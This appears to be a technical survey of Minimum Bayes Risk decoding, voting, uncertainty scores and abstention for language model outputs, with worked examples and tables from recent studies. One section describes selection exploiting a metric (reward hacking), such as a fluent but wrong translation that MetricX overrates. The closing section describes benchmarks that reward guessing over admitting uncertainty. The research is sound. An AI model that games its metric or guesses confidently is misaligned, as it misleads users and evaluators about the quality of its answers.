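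| Model and method | AlpacaEval, 7B | AlpacaEval, 13B | MT-Bench, 7B | MT-Bench, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, greedy | 5.2% | 8.2% | 5.43 | 5.85 |
| Before training, MBR | 10.0% | 13.6% | 5.78 | 6.31 |
| Trained on best-of-N choices, greedy | 6.4% | 12.8% | 5.88 | 6.56 |
| Trained on MBR choices, greedy | 8.9% | 15.3% | 6.14 | 6.75 |

After a model was trained on MBR choices, its single greedy answer was usually better than the answer MBR selection had found before training. Volunteers preferred the trained 13-billion-parameter model in 28 of 60 comparisons and the untrained one in 6. This is much stronger evidence than their ratings of MBR selection itself.

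The training method mattered. When Wu and colleagues trained the smaller model only to imitate the winning samples, its AlpacaEval score rose to just 6.5%. Replacing Prometheus with ROUGE brought no substantial gain either. Training on MBR choices also made answers longer in each round and made the larger model worse at maths, although the training requests included almost no maths.

*Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025) reports a similar result for models that locate errors in translations. When these models were trained on MBR choices, greedy search performed as well as MBR selection.

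### When the samples fall into groups

When a request has several good answers that differ widely, the candidate with the highest average similarity may be a compromise that nobody wants. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) gives an example in which a customer complains about a faulty router. The prompt tells the model to write either repair instructions or an email requesting a replacement, but not both. MBR selection with BLEURT returned a reply that mixed the two.

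For example, suppose 50% of samples are instructions, 40% are emails and 10% are mixtures of the two. The similarity is 0.6 between two samples of the same kind, 0.2 between an instruction and an email, and 0.5 between a mixture and either of the others.

| Candidate | Average similarity | Average when scores below 0.55 count as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Email | 0.39 | 0.24 |
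| Mixture | 0.51 | 0.06 |

The mixture scores highest on ordinary similarity because it is fairly close to everything. The last column uses the simplest of three remedies that Eikema and colleagues propose, a cut-off that gives no credit for rough similarity. Their second remedy is to group the samples and run MBR selection within the largest group. The third is to multiply each utility by a second similarity score, from an embedding model they trained to recognise the form of a text.

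To find out how common the problem is, they had a model write 350,000 responses to 3,000 prompts, with 25 responses of each kind per prompt. Each kind was a communicative purpose (such as asking or informing), an emotion or a format (such as a list or a paragraph). They checked whether the selected response would still have been selected if the program had compared it only with responses of its own kind. This was true for 36% of prompts with BERTScore and 48% with BLEURT. The cut-off raised these figures by 12 and 6 percentage points, sorting the responses into groups by 37 and 28, and the second similarity score by 39 and 29.

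A response can fail this test and still be good, so Eikema and colleagues also tried the remedies on ordinary requests. They used 30 samples from OLMo 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, and BERTScore as the utility function. They then used Prometheus to compare the answers with an older OpenAI model's on AlpacaEval and with GPT-4o's on MT-Bench. The table shows the percentage of wins.

| Benchmark | Ordinary MBR | Cut-off | Largest group | Second similarity score |
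|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 96.5% | 96.1% | 97.0% | 96.1% |
| MT-Bench, first turn | 76.3% | 90.0% | 80.0% | 78.8% |
| MT-Bench, both turns | 71.3% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 74.4% |

Only one of these differences is large, and it amounts to 11 of the 80 MT-Bench questions. The same cut-off did slightly worse than ordinary MBR selection in the other two tests. Prometheus also preferred a 13-billion-parameter model's answers to GPT-4o's nine times in ten, which is hard to believe and casts doubt on it as a judge here. Eikema and colleagues checked whether the gains were larger on requests whose samples varied more in form, and found no clear pattern. Their remedies work as designed, but there is little evidence yet that they produce better answers.

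A judge model may avoid some bad compromises without any of these changes. BLEURT takes only the two texts as input, whereas a judge can also be given the request, so it can lower the score of a reply that ignores the instruction to choose one format.

Sorting samples into groups does not help when the groups contradict each other. If 60% of samples answer yes and 40% answer no, the program returns yes, and the reader never learns how close it was. Yes is still the better single answer if both mistakes are equally bad. The expected loss accounts for the 40%, so a program can use that loss to decide whether to answer.

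### When the winner exploits the metric

Like best-of-N, MBR selection is open to reward hacking, because it may select an output that the metric overrates. This makes improvements hard to measure, since scores on the metric used for selection will rise whether or not the outputs get better.

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested this at Google with 128 translations per sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro. Raters marked errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. Selecting with a single learned metric did not generally improve on greedy search, although other learned metrics scored the selected translations higher. For Chinese to English, the translations selected with Google's MetricX were significantly worse than the greedy ones.

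In one Chinese passage, a customer asks whether an order has shipped, and the seller replies that it has not but can ship in the afternoon. MBR selection with MetricX chose a fluent translation in which the item was out of stock. MetricX compares a translation only with the pseudo-references, not with the Chinese original, so a fluent mistake can be selected if enough samples share it.

Earlier studies found that people preferred MBR translations to greedy ones. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that selection helped older models mainly by improving fluency, and that newer models already write fluently. The raters' scores fit this explanation, since selection with a single metric often improved fluency or style but usually made accuracy worse. However, the study used only one translation model and one rater per passage.

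Their remedy is to rank all the candidates by each of several metrics and return the one with the best average rank. A translation that comes first on one metric and 60th on two others has an average rank of about 40, so it loses to one that comes fifth on all three. Raters found significantly fewer errors with the best combination, which included both learned and word-overlap metrics, than with greedy search. Combining metrics works to the extent that they have different weaknesses. In the shipping example, the out-of-stock translation scored low on two other metrics, and the combination chose an accurate one.

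Researchers often try to avoid the measurement problem by selecting outputs with one metric and evaluating them with another. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) found in *Adding Chocolate to MINT* that this is not enough if the metrics are related. They translated from English to Chinese with 20 samples per sentence and measured the results with COMET, BLEURT and chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters.

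| Method | COMET | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.2 | 72.9 | 43.2 |
| MBR with COMET | 88.4 | 72.6 | 39.8 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.1 | 74.3 | 38.9 |

The score on each learned metric rose when that metric was the utility function, while scores on the other two measures fell. In the other three translation directions tested, the learned metrics agreed about the effects of selection. This agreement is weak evidence of quality, because the metrics have similar training data and can share errors.

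Judge models had the same problem. When Pombal and colleagues used Prometheus to select translations from Chinese to English, the average Prometheus score rose from 3.54 to 4.06, but COMET fell from 81.6 to 80.8 and chrF from 49.8 to 47.0. Wu and colleagues also used Prometheus for selection, and their main evidence of improvement came from another language model, GPT-4o. However, they found that GPT-4o's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.12 with the average utilities from Prometheus, so the two judges probably do not share a strong bias. The volunteers' preference for the trained model is more convincing than either judge's scores.

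Pombal and colleagues also propose a way to correct the evaluation. They train a program to predict the metric's score from the scores of other metrics, using translations from systems that did not use the metric. For a system that did use the metric for selection, the prediction replaces the inflated score. On most language pairs in a 2024 test set, this method ranked translations more accurately than the leading metrics did. It does not change which output the system selects.

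*Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) takes the simpler precaution of using one metric for selection and five others for evaluation, along with human ratings for English-to-Japanese translation. The human ratings matter most because one of the five evaluation metrics belongs to the same family as the selection metric.

### When the right answer is rare or the common one is vague

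A vague answer can be selected because it is moderately similar to every other answer. Suppose 40% of samples date a bridge to 1869, 30% to 1874 and 30% to "the late nineteenth century". The similarity measure gives identical answers a utility of 1, the two years 0.2 against each other, and the vague answer 0.5 against either year. The vague answer has an expected utility of 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.65, while 1869 has 0.40 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.2 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.61.

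Whether this is a fault depends on what the reader needs. If only the exact year is very useful, the vague answer should have a lower utility when a year is right. Reducing that utility from 0.5 to 0.3 lowers the vague answer's expected utility to 0.51, so 1869 is selected. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, selection with Prometheus produced slightly longer answers than greedy search, with about the same variety of words. This suggests that a judge that credits detail does not push the choice towards generic text, although length and variety are only rough signs of how specific an answer is.

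Rare correct answers are a harder problem because, as the number of samples grows, voting becomes almost certain to pick the most probable answer, whether or not it is right. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of getting each of six questions right, with one wrong answer more likely, and a 60% chance on each of four others. A single sample per question gets an average of 3.6 right. Voting over many samples raises that to about four, but the chance of getting each of the first six right falls to almost zero.

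*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) found this pattern in two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions. With 64 samples, voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% and from 27.3% to 31.3%.

Voting works best when wrong answers are scattered, and models that reason at length may scatter them less. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on a set of maths problems, the probability rose from 38% to 51%. But reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right, from an average of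 37% to 14%, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Althoubi tested seven methods that give confident samples more votes, which might rescue rare correct answers. Across eight models and five benchmarks, none of the 280 combinations beat plain voting after correction for the number of tests.

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested majority voting on 150 competition maths questions, with 16 samples from each of three open reasoning models. The vote was right 78.4% of the time, and the right answer was among the samples 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the samples included the right answer in 43% of cases, so even a perfect way of choosing among them would have left most of the errors.

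The same models then wrote eight programs to solve each question. If at least six programs agreed on an answer different from the vote, that answer replaced it. This corrected 2.6 wrong votes per 100 cases and changed no correct ones. Eight more samples of ordinary reasoning rarely changed the result. Running a program adds evidence that the reasoning samples do not contain.

### Comparing in both directions

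Since many measures are asymmetric, it may help to compare each candidate with each pseudo-reference in both directions. Sakai and colleagues developed a version of MBR selection that does this. For each pseudo-reference, their program divides the candidates' utilities by their total, which gives shares $P(c \mid r)$ that add up to 1. It then swaps the two texts and calculates shares $P(r \mid c)$ in the same way. Two further terms, $P(c)$ and $P(r)$, are weights for the candidate and the pseudo-reference. The program returns the candidate with the highest value of

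$$\sum_{r} \sqrt{P(r \mid c)^{\alpha}\, P(c)^{\beta}\, P(c \mid r)^{\gamma}\, P(r)^{\delta}}$$

The exponents determine how much each term counts. Setting $\gamma$ and $\delta$ to 1 and the other two to 0 gives ordinary MBR selection.

Sakai and colleagues tried nine values for each exponent, using four utility functions on translation and fewer on summaries and image captions. Giving the reversed comparison more weight worsened results with BLEU and chrF but improved them with BERTScore. BERTScore gives the same value in both directions, so the reversed comparison adds no new information and the improvement must come from the rescaling. Giving $P(r)$ more weight helped with BLEU and BERTScore but had mixed effects with chrF and COMET. This may explain why weighting samples by their probability has worked in some studies and not in others.

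For a given utility function, the best exponents were similar for translation, summaries and captions, so a developer could tune them on one task and reuse them on another. The benefit may be very small, though. In Sakai and colleagues' example, exponents tuned on the 2022 test set for English-to-German translation raised chrF on the 2023 set from 50.05 to 50.18. They evaluated with the same metrics they used for selection, so the results do not show whether readers would notice any improvement.

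## Using the remaining expected loss to decide whether to answer

MBR selection always returns something, even when the samples have little in common. The returned output still has an expected loss, and the program has already calculated it in order to make the choice. If the similarity $s$ runs from 0 to 1 and the loss is $1 - s$, the remaining risk of the chosen output $c^*$ is

$$\hat{R}(c^*) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \bigl(1 - s(c^*, r_j)\bigr)$$

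The remaining expected loss is the average disagreement between the returned output and the pseudo-references. Each comparison is between two complete outputs, so the loss measures doubt about the whole answer.

### Holding back when the risk is high

Suppose someone asks a model how much notice a lease requires, and the program draws five samples, all worded differently. Two answers have a similarity of 0.9 if they give the same notice period and 0.2 if they give different ones. The table shows two possible sets of samples.

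| | Samples | Returned answer | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | Two months (five times) | Two months | 0.10 |
| Scattered | Two months (twice), one month, three months, no notice | Two months | 0.625 |

In the second row, the returned answer has a loss of 0.1 against one of the other samples and 0.8 against each of the remaining three, for an average of 0.625. The program returns the same answer in both rows, but it is well supported only in the first.

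A developer can let the program decline to answer by adding "hold back" to its choices, with a fixed loss $\lambda$. As with taking the umbrella, this loss is the same whatever turns out to be true. The program then answers only if $\hat{R}(c^*) < \lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.3$, it answers in the first case and refers the user to the lease in the second.

The threshold is easy to interpret if the loss is 0 for the same final answer and 1 for a different one. The remaining risk is then the share of samples that disagree, so a threshold of 0.3 requires more than 70% agreement. The risk is harder to interpret with graded similarity, where the 0.10 in the first row comes entirely from differences in wording. The risk also depends on details that don't affect which output is selected. For example, the 0.625 would fall to 0.5 if the program also compared each output with itself.

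A request for a poem will produce samples that differ widely even when they are all good, so developers have to use test cases to set the threshold for answering for each task and similarity measure.

### Combining disagreement with the model's own probability

The model's own probability for the answer is another sign of confidence, and the remaining risk leaves it out. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, combine the two. Their method works on any answer, including one from greedy search:

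1. Take the answer $y^*$ and calculate the model's doubt about it, $u(y^* \mid x) = -\log p(y^* \mid x)$. This is 0 for a probability of 1 and grows as the probability falls.
2. Draw $M$ samples for the same request.
3. Compare $y^*$ with each sample and average the disagreement.
4. Multiply the two numbers.

$$\hat{U}(y^* \mid x) = u(y^* \mid x) \cdot \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \bigl(1 - s(y^*, y_i)\bigr)$$

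The table shows how the product can change the ranking of three answers.

| Answer | Probability | $-\log p$ | Disagreement | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, samples agree | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Long, samples agree | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Short, samples scattered | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.625 | 0.75 |

The long answer looks the most doubtful by probability alone, but that may be only because it is long. The product ranks the scattered case as the most doubtful.

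Vashurin and colleagues present the product as an expected loss, with $u(y^* \mid x)\,(1 - s(y^*, y'))$ as the loss if $y'$ is right. This loss is unusual because the harm from a wrong answer does not normally depend on the probability the model assigned to it. The product is easier to justify as a way of ranking answers than as an estimate of the harm a mistake would do.

A score's ranking of answers can be evaluated by rejecting the most doubtful answers first and tracking the average quality of the rest until half are gone. The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) divides the score's improvement over random rejection by the improvement a perfect ranking would give. If average quality along the curve is 0.70 with random rejection, 0.80 with the score and 0.90 with a perfect ranking, the PRR is 0.5. A score that ranks answers no better than chance has a PRR of 0.

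The experiments used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets, two translation datasets and one news summarization dataset. The table gives the PRR for greedy answers.

| Model and task | Probability alone | Disagreement alone | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, questions | 0.409 | 0.437 | 0.451 |
| Llama, translation | 0.399 | 0.421 | 0.519 |
| Llama, summaries | 0.328 | 0.024 | 0.378 |
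| Mistral, questions | 0.475 | 0.471 | 0.509 |
| Mistral, translation | 0.383 | 0.392 | 0.497 |
| Mistral, summaries | 0.287 | 0.051 | 0.330 |
| Falcon, questions | 0.475 | 0.494 | 0.511 |
| Falcon, translation | 0.356 | 0.416 | 0.505 |
| Falcon, summaries | 0.201 | 0.226 | 0.257 |

The product came first in every row. Its lead over the better single signal was about 0.1 on translation, but only 0.01 to 0.03 on questions. On summaries by Llama and Mistral, disagreement alone was little better than chance.

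The product did not do best on every dataset. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, probability alone did slightly better than the product for all three models (0.508 against 0.485 for Llama). A multiple-choice answer has only one wording, so its probability already measures confidence in the answer, and comparing samples adds little. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, disagreement alone did better than the product for Llama (0.375 against 0.349) and Falcon (0.408 against 0.396).

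The results also depend on how the system picks its answer. When it returned the most probable of several samples, disagreement alone scored higher than the product on questions for all three models, by 0.05 to 0.10. Dividing $\log p$ by the answer's length made the product the best signal on questions again, although for Llama's summaries the length-adjusted probability alone was slightly better than the product (0.458 against 0.450). When MBR selection picked the answer, the product without length adjustment scored higher than either signal alone in seven of the nine model-task combinations.

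Samples that give a good uncertainty score may not be good candidate answers. On school maths problems, Falcon's greedy answers were right 77.6% of the time, but the answers MBR selected from samples drawn at temperature 1 were right only 41.9% of the time. A system can instead take the greedy answer as its candidate and use the samples only to decide whether to return it.

Drawing samples for every request takes a lot of computation, so Vashurin and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the disagreement from the model's internal representation of its greedy answer. Training it requires samples but no correct answers. For Llama, the PRR with predicted disagreement was 0.449 on questions, 0.502 on translation and 0.358 on summaries, close to the results with real samples.

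### A separate test of the combined score

In *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025) tested the combined score on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using ten samples per question. They also asked the model to state its confidence. The table shows the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance.

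| Questions | Stated confidence | Probability alone | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 0.646 | 0.673 | 0.687 |
| About a given passage | 0.573 | 0.836 | 0.844 |
| Trivia | 0.700 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| School maths | 0.548 | 0.838 | 0.786 |

Simply asking the model worked worst. On the maths problems, its stated confidence averaged 98.8%, while 65.1% of its answers were right.

The comparison between probability and the product is less clear. Hobelsberger and colleagues judge the product the most reliable method overall, but it was only slightly better than probability on two sets of questions, tied on the third and clearly worse on maths. Its calibration error was lower on three of the four sets. However, they rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 using the range in each test set, so an answer's confidence depended partly on the other questions in the set.

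Vashurin and colleagues found that the product improved Llama's PRR on the same maths benchmark from 0.324 to 0.372. The two studies used different models and similarity measures, so it is hard to tell why they disagree. A developer would need to test both scores on the intended task before deciding whether to generate the extra samples.

Multiplication also has a weakness when all the samples agree with the answer. The disagreement is then zero, so the product is zero too, however improbable the answer was. For high-risk uses, Hobelsberger and colleagues suggest a more cautious rule that takes the larger of the two factors instead of their product. This rule would withhold more answers, and the two factors would first have to be put on a common scale.

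### Computing the best answer instead of picking a sample

Both methods so far compare texts. When answers have a simpler form, a program can compute the best one directly, as with the mean of three estimates in the earlier example. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann, 2026) converts each sample to such a form before calculating the risk. The table gives the paper's formulas for five forms. These formulas also make it unnecessary to compare every pair of samples.

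| Form of the answer | Loss | Best answer | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One category | 1 if the categories differ, otherwise 0 | The most frequent category | Share of samples in other categories |
| Set of items | Number of items in only one of the two sets | Every item in at least half the samples | For each item, the share of samples with it or without it, whichever is smaller, added up |
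| Graph of facts | Number of links in only one of the two graphs | Every link in at least half the samples | The same sum, over links |
| Embedding of length 1 | 1 minus the inner product | The average embedding, rescaled to length 1 | 1 minus the length of the average |
| Probabilities of outcomes | Kullback–Leibler divergence | The average probabilities | Average divergence of the samples from that average |

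Suppose the question is which oceans border the United States, and three samples list the Pacific and Atlantic, the Pacific and Arctic, and the Atlantic and Arctic. Each ocean appears in two of the three samples, so the best answer is all three oceans, which is correct even though no sample listed all three. Its remaining risk is 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1, while each of the sampled sets has a risk of 4/3.

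Tomov and colleagues describe a case in which each sample names just one ocean, either the Pacific, the Atlantic or the Indian. No ocean appears in half the samples, so the best answer is the empty set, again with a risk of 1. They treat the empty set as an abstention, and the program has to present it as one, because a user who sees an empty list may conclude that no ocean borders the country. The equal risks also show that risk does not measure how useful an answer is.

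They prove that, for questions with one right answer, the average loss between the right answer and the model's samples is at least as large as the remaining risk. This is because the remaining risk is the lowest average loss of any possible answer, and the right answer is one of those. A high risk therefore guarantees that the samples are, on average, far from the truth, but a low risk does not guarantee that they are close to it, since they may agree on a mistake. The proof requires a search over all possible answers, so it does not cover ordinary MBR selection, which considers only the candidates.

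The experiments used four models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families, with 20 samples per request. The table gives the average loss (lower is better) for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model.

| Task | Greedy | Best sample | Computed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with several answers (sets) | 0.714 | 0.674 | 0.601 |
| Summaries (graphs) | 2.020 | 1.846 | 1.597 |
| Translation (embeddings) | 0.115 | 0.114 | 0.109 |
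| Trivia (categories) | 0.418 | 0.416 | 0.416 |

For trivia, the computed answer is a majority vote, so it cannot improve on the best sample. The gains on other tasks are in the same loss that the method minimises, and results on other measures were more mixed. On questions with several answers, the F1 score, which balances missing items against wrong ones, rose only from 0.673 to 0.684, and beam search also scored 0.684. The COMET score for translation did not change, because the program had to return the nearest sampled text. Summaries improved from 0.845 to 0.889 on a separate measure of consistency with the source article. In general, the computed answer helped most when the samples varied widely.

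Averaged over the models, the remaining risk had a higher PRR than the other uncertainty scores, including CoCoA, on four of the five forms. On the fifth, single categories, it was competitive with the others. Part of its advantage comes from measuring uncertainty with the same loss that defines a good answer, and a developer can do this only if they know that loss.

The method also needs a reliable way to convert text to the chosen form, often using another language model. If the user wants text, the program has to convert the result back, which may not be feasible.

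### When several answers are acceptable

Samples can vary widely even when the model has the relevant knowledge. Two good teachers may respond differently to the same mistake, and two reviewers may give the same paper different scores. A threshold on the remaining risk would withhold answers in such cases even if most of them were acceptable.

Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, studied these two examples, tutoring in maths and reviewing scientific papers. Instead of comparing outputs with each other, they average over the choice on which people disagree. With $\omega$ for a tutoring strategy or a review score, and $u(y, \omega)$ for how good output $y$ is if $\omega$ is the right choice, their rule is

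$$y^* = \arg\max_{y} \sum_{\omega} p(\omega \mid x)\, u(y, \omega)$$

They compare this with a cautious rule that judges each output by its worst plausible case. To decide which cases are plausible, they use conformal prediction, which turns a classifier's probabilities into a set of options. A threshold chosen on separate examples ensures that the set contains the right option at least, say, 90% of the time. The rule then picks the output whose lowest utility over that set is highest.

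Suppose a tutor should ask a guiding question with probability 0.7 and explain the error with probability 0.3. Both strategies are in the plausible set.

| Reply | Utility if asking is right | Utility if explaining is right | Expected utility | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pointed question about the faulty step | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.3 |
| "Have another look at your working" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

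The expected-utility rule picks the pointed question, while the cautious rule picks the vague reply because that reply is never very bad. Daheim and Gurevych found that both kinds of rule could improve tutoring replies and reviews, but the cautious one sometimes made them worse by favouring generic text. The expected-utility rule also seemed less sensitive to errors in the probabilities of the strategies or scores.

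Those probabilities can be poor. When Daheim and Gurevych asked a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict review scores, it put nearly all the probability on one score. The usual guarantee for conformal prediction also assumes that each case has one right label. If several labels are legitimate, the threshold can be set using several human labels per example. This lowers the theoretical guarantee from 90% to 80%, although coverage often stays near 90% in practice. The guarantee holds on average over many papers, not for each paper.

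The system can also use a set of plausible options to return a review with a range of likely scores instead of declining to answer. The range shows the author how much reviewers might disagree.

### What a single score leaves out

Suppose a model drafts an email with ten claims, and the loss is the share of claims that differ between two drafts. In one case, nine claims are the same in every sample, but half the samples give a different date for the meeting than the draft does. The remaining expected loss is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. In another case, each of the ten claims differs from the draft in 5% of the samples, and the remaining expected loss is again 0.05.

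With a threshold of 0.3, the program sends both emails without a warning, although the first has an even chance of containing the wrong date. Lowering the threshold below 0.05 would hold back both emails, including the nine sound claims in the first. The score does not identify the date as the uncertain part because it is an average over the whole email. For a set of items, the program could look at each item's contribution to the risk, but it would first have to divide an ordinary text into parts that can be compared across samples.

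## When to assert, mark or leave out a span

A program that scores an email only as a whole can either send it or hold it back. One that scores each span separately can assert the sound parts, mark a doubtful date for the reader to check, and leave out a name that is probably wrong. For each span, it again chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

### The rule for a single span

Johnson, Tarlow and Walder (2023), in *R-U-SURE?*, propose a simple set of scores for code suggestions, and the same scores work for prose. Asserting a span scores 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. Marking it scores $\alpha$ if it is right and $-\beta$ if it is wrong, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both below 1. Leaving it out scores 0, because the user is no better or worse off than without the model.

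If the span is right with probability $p$, the expected values are

$$\begin{aligned} V_{\text{assert}} &= p - (1-p) = 2p - 1 \\ V_{\text{mark}} &= \alpha p - \beta(1-p) = (\alpha+\beta)p - \beta \\ V_{\text{leave out}} &= 0 \end{aligned}$$

Asserting beats marking when $2p - 1 > (\alpha+\beta)p - \beta$. Collecting the terms in $p$ gives $(2-\alpha-\beta)p > 1-\beta$, so the program should assert the span when

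$$p > \frac{1-\beta}{2-\alpha-\beta}$$

Marking beats leaving out when $(\alpha+\beta)p > \beta$, so the program should leave the span out when

$$p < \frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

Between these two thresholds, the model should mark the span. In an illustration, Johnson and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.3$, which give thresholds of 0.7 and 0.3.

Marking a span can be the best option only if the lower threshold is below the upper one. Multiplying out this inequality reduces it to $\beta < \alpha$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, both thresholds are 0.5. If $\beta$ is larger, marking is never the best option, and the program should assert spans with a probability above 0.5 and leave out the rest.

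### Ten samples and one sentence

Suppose a model drafts the sentence "The inspection is at the Hull depot on 14 May, and Martin Reeve will lead it." The program draws ten more samples for the same request. Nine contain the Hull depot, five contain 14 May and two contain Martin Reeve. If we use these shares as the probabilities and set $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the three options have the following expected values.

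| Span | Agreement | Assert | Mark | Leave out | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the Hull depot | 9 of 10 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | Assert |
| 14 May | 5 of 10 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | Mark |
| Martin Reeve | 2 of 10 | −0.6 | −0.1 | 0 | Leave out |

The reader sees "The inspection is at the Hull depot on 14 May", with the date marked. Choosing the best option for each span gives a total value of 1.0, compared with 0.7 for marking all three spans and 0.2 for asserting them all. (Adding the values treats each span as a separate decision, although in practice a program has to choose many spans jointly.) Without marking, the date would have an average value of zero, whether the program asserted it or left it out.

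Ten samples give only a rough estimate of $p$. If a span's true probability is 0.65, there is about a 26% chance that at least eight of the ten samples will agree with it, and the program will then assert a span that it should have marked. This mistake lowers the expected value only from 0.35 to 0.30, because asserting and marking are worth almost the same near the threshold. A larger error is possible if the model is poorly calibrated.

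The rule applies only to the wording of the draft. If the other eight samples all named the same person, a draft with that name would be a better starting point. The program also can't leave out some spans, because a sentence needs its verb and a function call needs its arguments. It marks these spans if their probability is below 0.7 and asserts them otherwise.

### What the two numbers stand for

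The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ summarise how a mark affects the user's time and risk. Suppose looking up the date of the inspection takes ten minutes, and checking a date already in the text takes three. A correct date saves the user ten minutes if it is unmarked and seven if it is marked, so $\alpha$ is 0.7. A wrong date that is marked adds three minutes of checking to the lookup the user would have done anyway, so $\beta$ is 0.3.

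A loss of 1 for a wrong assertion means that an unmarked wrong date wastes ten minutes of the user's time on average, allowing for the chance that nobody notices the mistake until people turn up on the wrong day.

In this example, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ add up to 1, so the thresholds are $\beta$ and $1 - \beta$. If checking took one minute, marking would be best for any probability between 0.1 and 0.9. If it took five minutes, marking would never be better than both of the other options. Marks are therefore most useful where checking is much quicker than finding the answer, as with a date that also appears in a calendar.

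The numbers also depend on whether users check marked spans and notice the mistakes in them. If users overlook one marked mistake in five, and each mistake they overlook loses the user another ten minutes, $\beta$ rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The marking zone then shrinks to the range from 0.42 to 0.625.

A wrong assertion can also do far more harm than a right one does good, as with a dose of medicine. If it costs $c$ instead of 1, the threshold for asserting becomes

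$$p > \frac{c-\beta}{(1-\alpha)+(c-\beta)}$$

With $c = 10$ and the original $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the threshold for asserting is 0.97. Ten samples are too few to establish that, because a span that is right only 90% of the time has a 35% chance of appearing in all ten. A program for high-stakes text needs more samples or some other evidence before it asserts anything. The threshold for leaving out stays at 0.3, since it does not depend on $c$.

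### The reject option

Statisticians use the term "reject option" for withholding a whole answer at a fixed penalty, as in the lease example. Johnson and colleagues cite Chow's 1957 work as an early source. A typical case is a machine that sorts letters by handwritten postcode and passes the illegible ones to a clerk.

The clerk spends the same amount of time whether or not the machine's best guess was right, because the clerk never uses that guess. A marked span shows the guess to the reader, so the value of marking rises with $p$, and marking needs a second threshold. In the inspection example, when $p$ is below 0.3, the guess is wrong so often that showing it wastes more of the reader's time than it saves.

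Rejection remains the better choice if even a correct guess is useless, which happens when checking it takes as long as doing the work from scratch.

### Hedging words

Language models can already express doubt in words such as "probably" or "I think". In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models that had not been asked to express their confidence hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones.

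Hedged answers were right 36.0% of the time and unhedged ones 59.8%. Both rates fall between the thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7, so a program with these thresholds would mark the answer whether or not the model hedged.

Hedges worked no better when the model had to guess what the question was about. Some questions in the study didn't specify which person or thing they referred to, and 52.0% of the answers to them were wrong. Models hedged 27.3% of these wrong answers, compared with 22.3% of wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context. Comparing samples may reveal more than hedges do, because samples can make different assumptions.

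A model generates hedges as part of its text, and no developer has set a probability threshold for using them, so "probably" could mean 55% or 95%. Stating the number is more precise but can sound absurd. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model saying it is 1/365 certain of someone's birthday.

A model can also avoid a doubtful detail by being less specific. Suppose nine of the ten samples put the inspection in May, although only five give the 14th. If "in May" scores 0.4 when it is right and −1 when it is wrong, its expected value is 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.26, slightly better than the 0.2 for marking the exact date. But the program then has to write a new phrase and estimate how useful it is, whereas marking leaves the text unchanged.

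### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it guessed three different dates, all wrong. A program that compared these samples would find no agreement and leave the date out.

Kalai and colleagues argue that such guessing persists because of how developers test models. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p$, so it beats "I don't know" whenever $p$ is above zero. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who optimise their models for these tests may therefore be encouraging them to guess.

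Their remedy is to state a confidence target $t$ in the instructions and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. Answering then has a positive expected score when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

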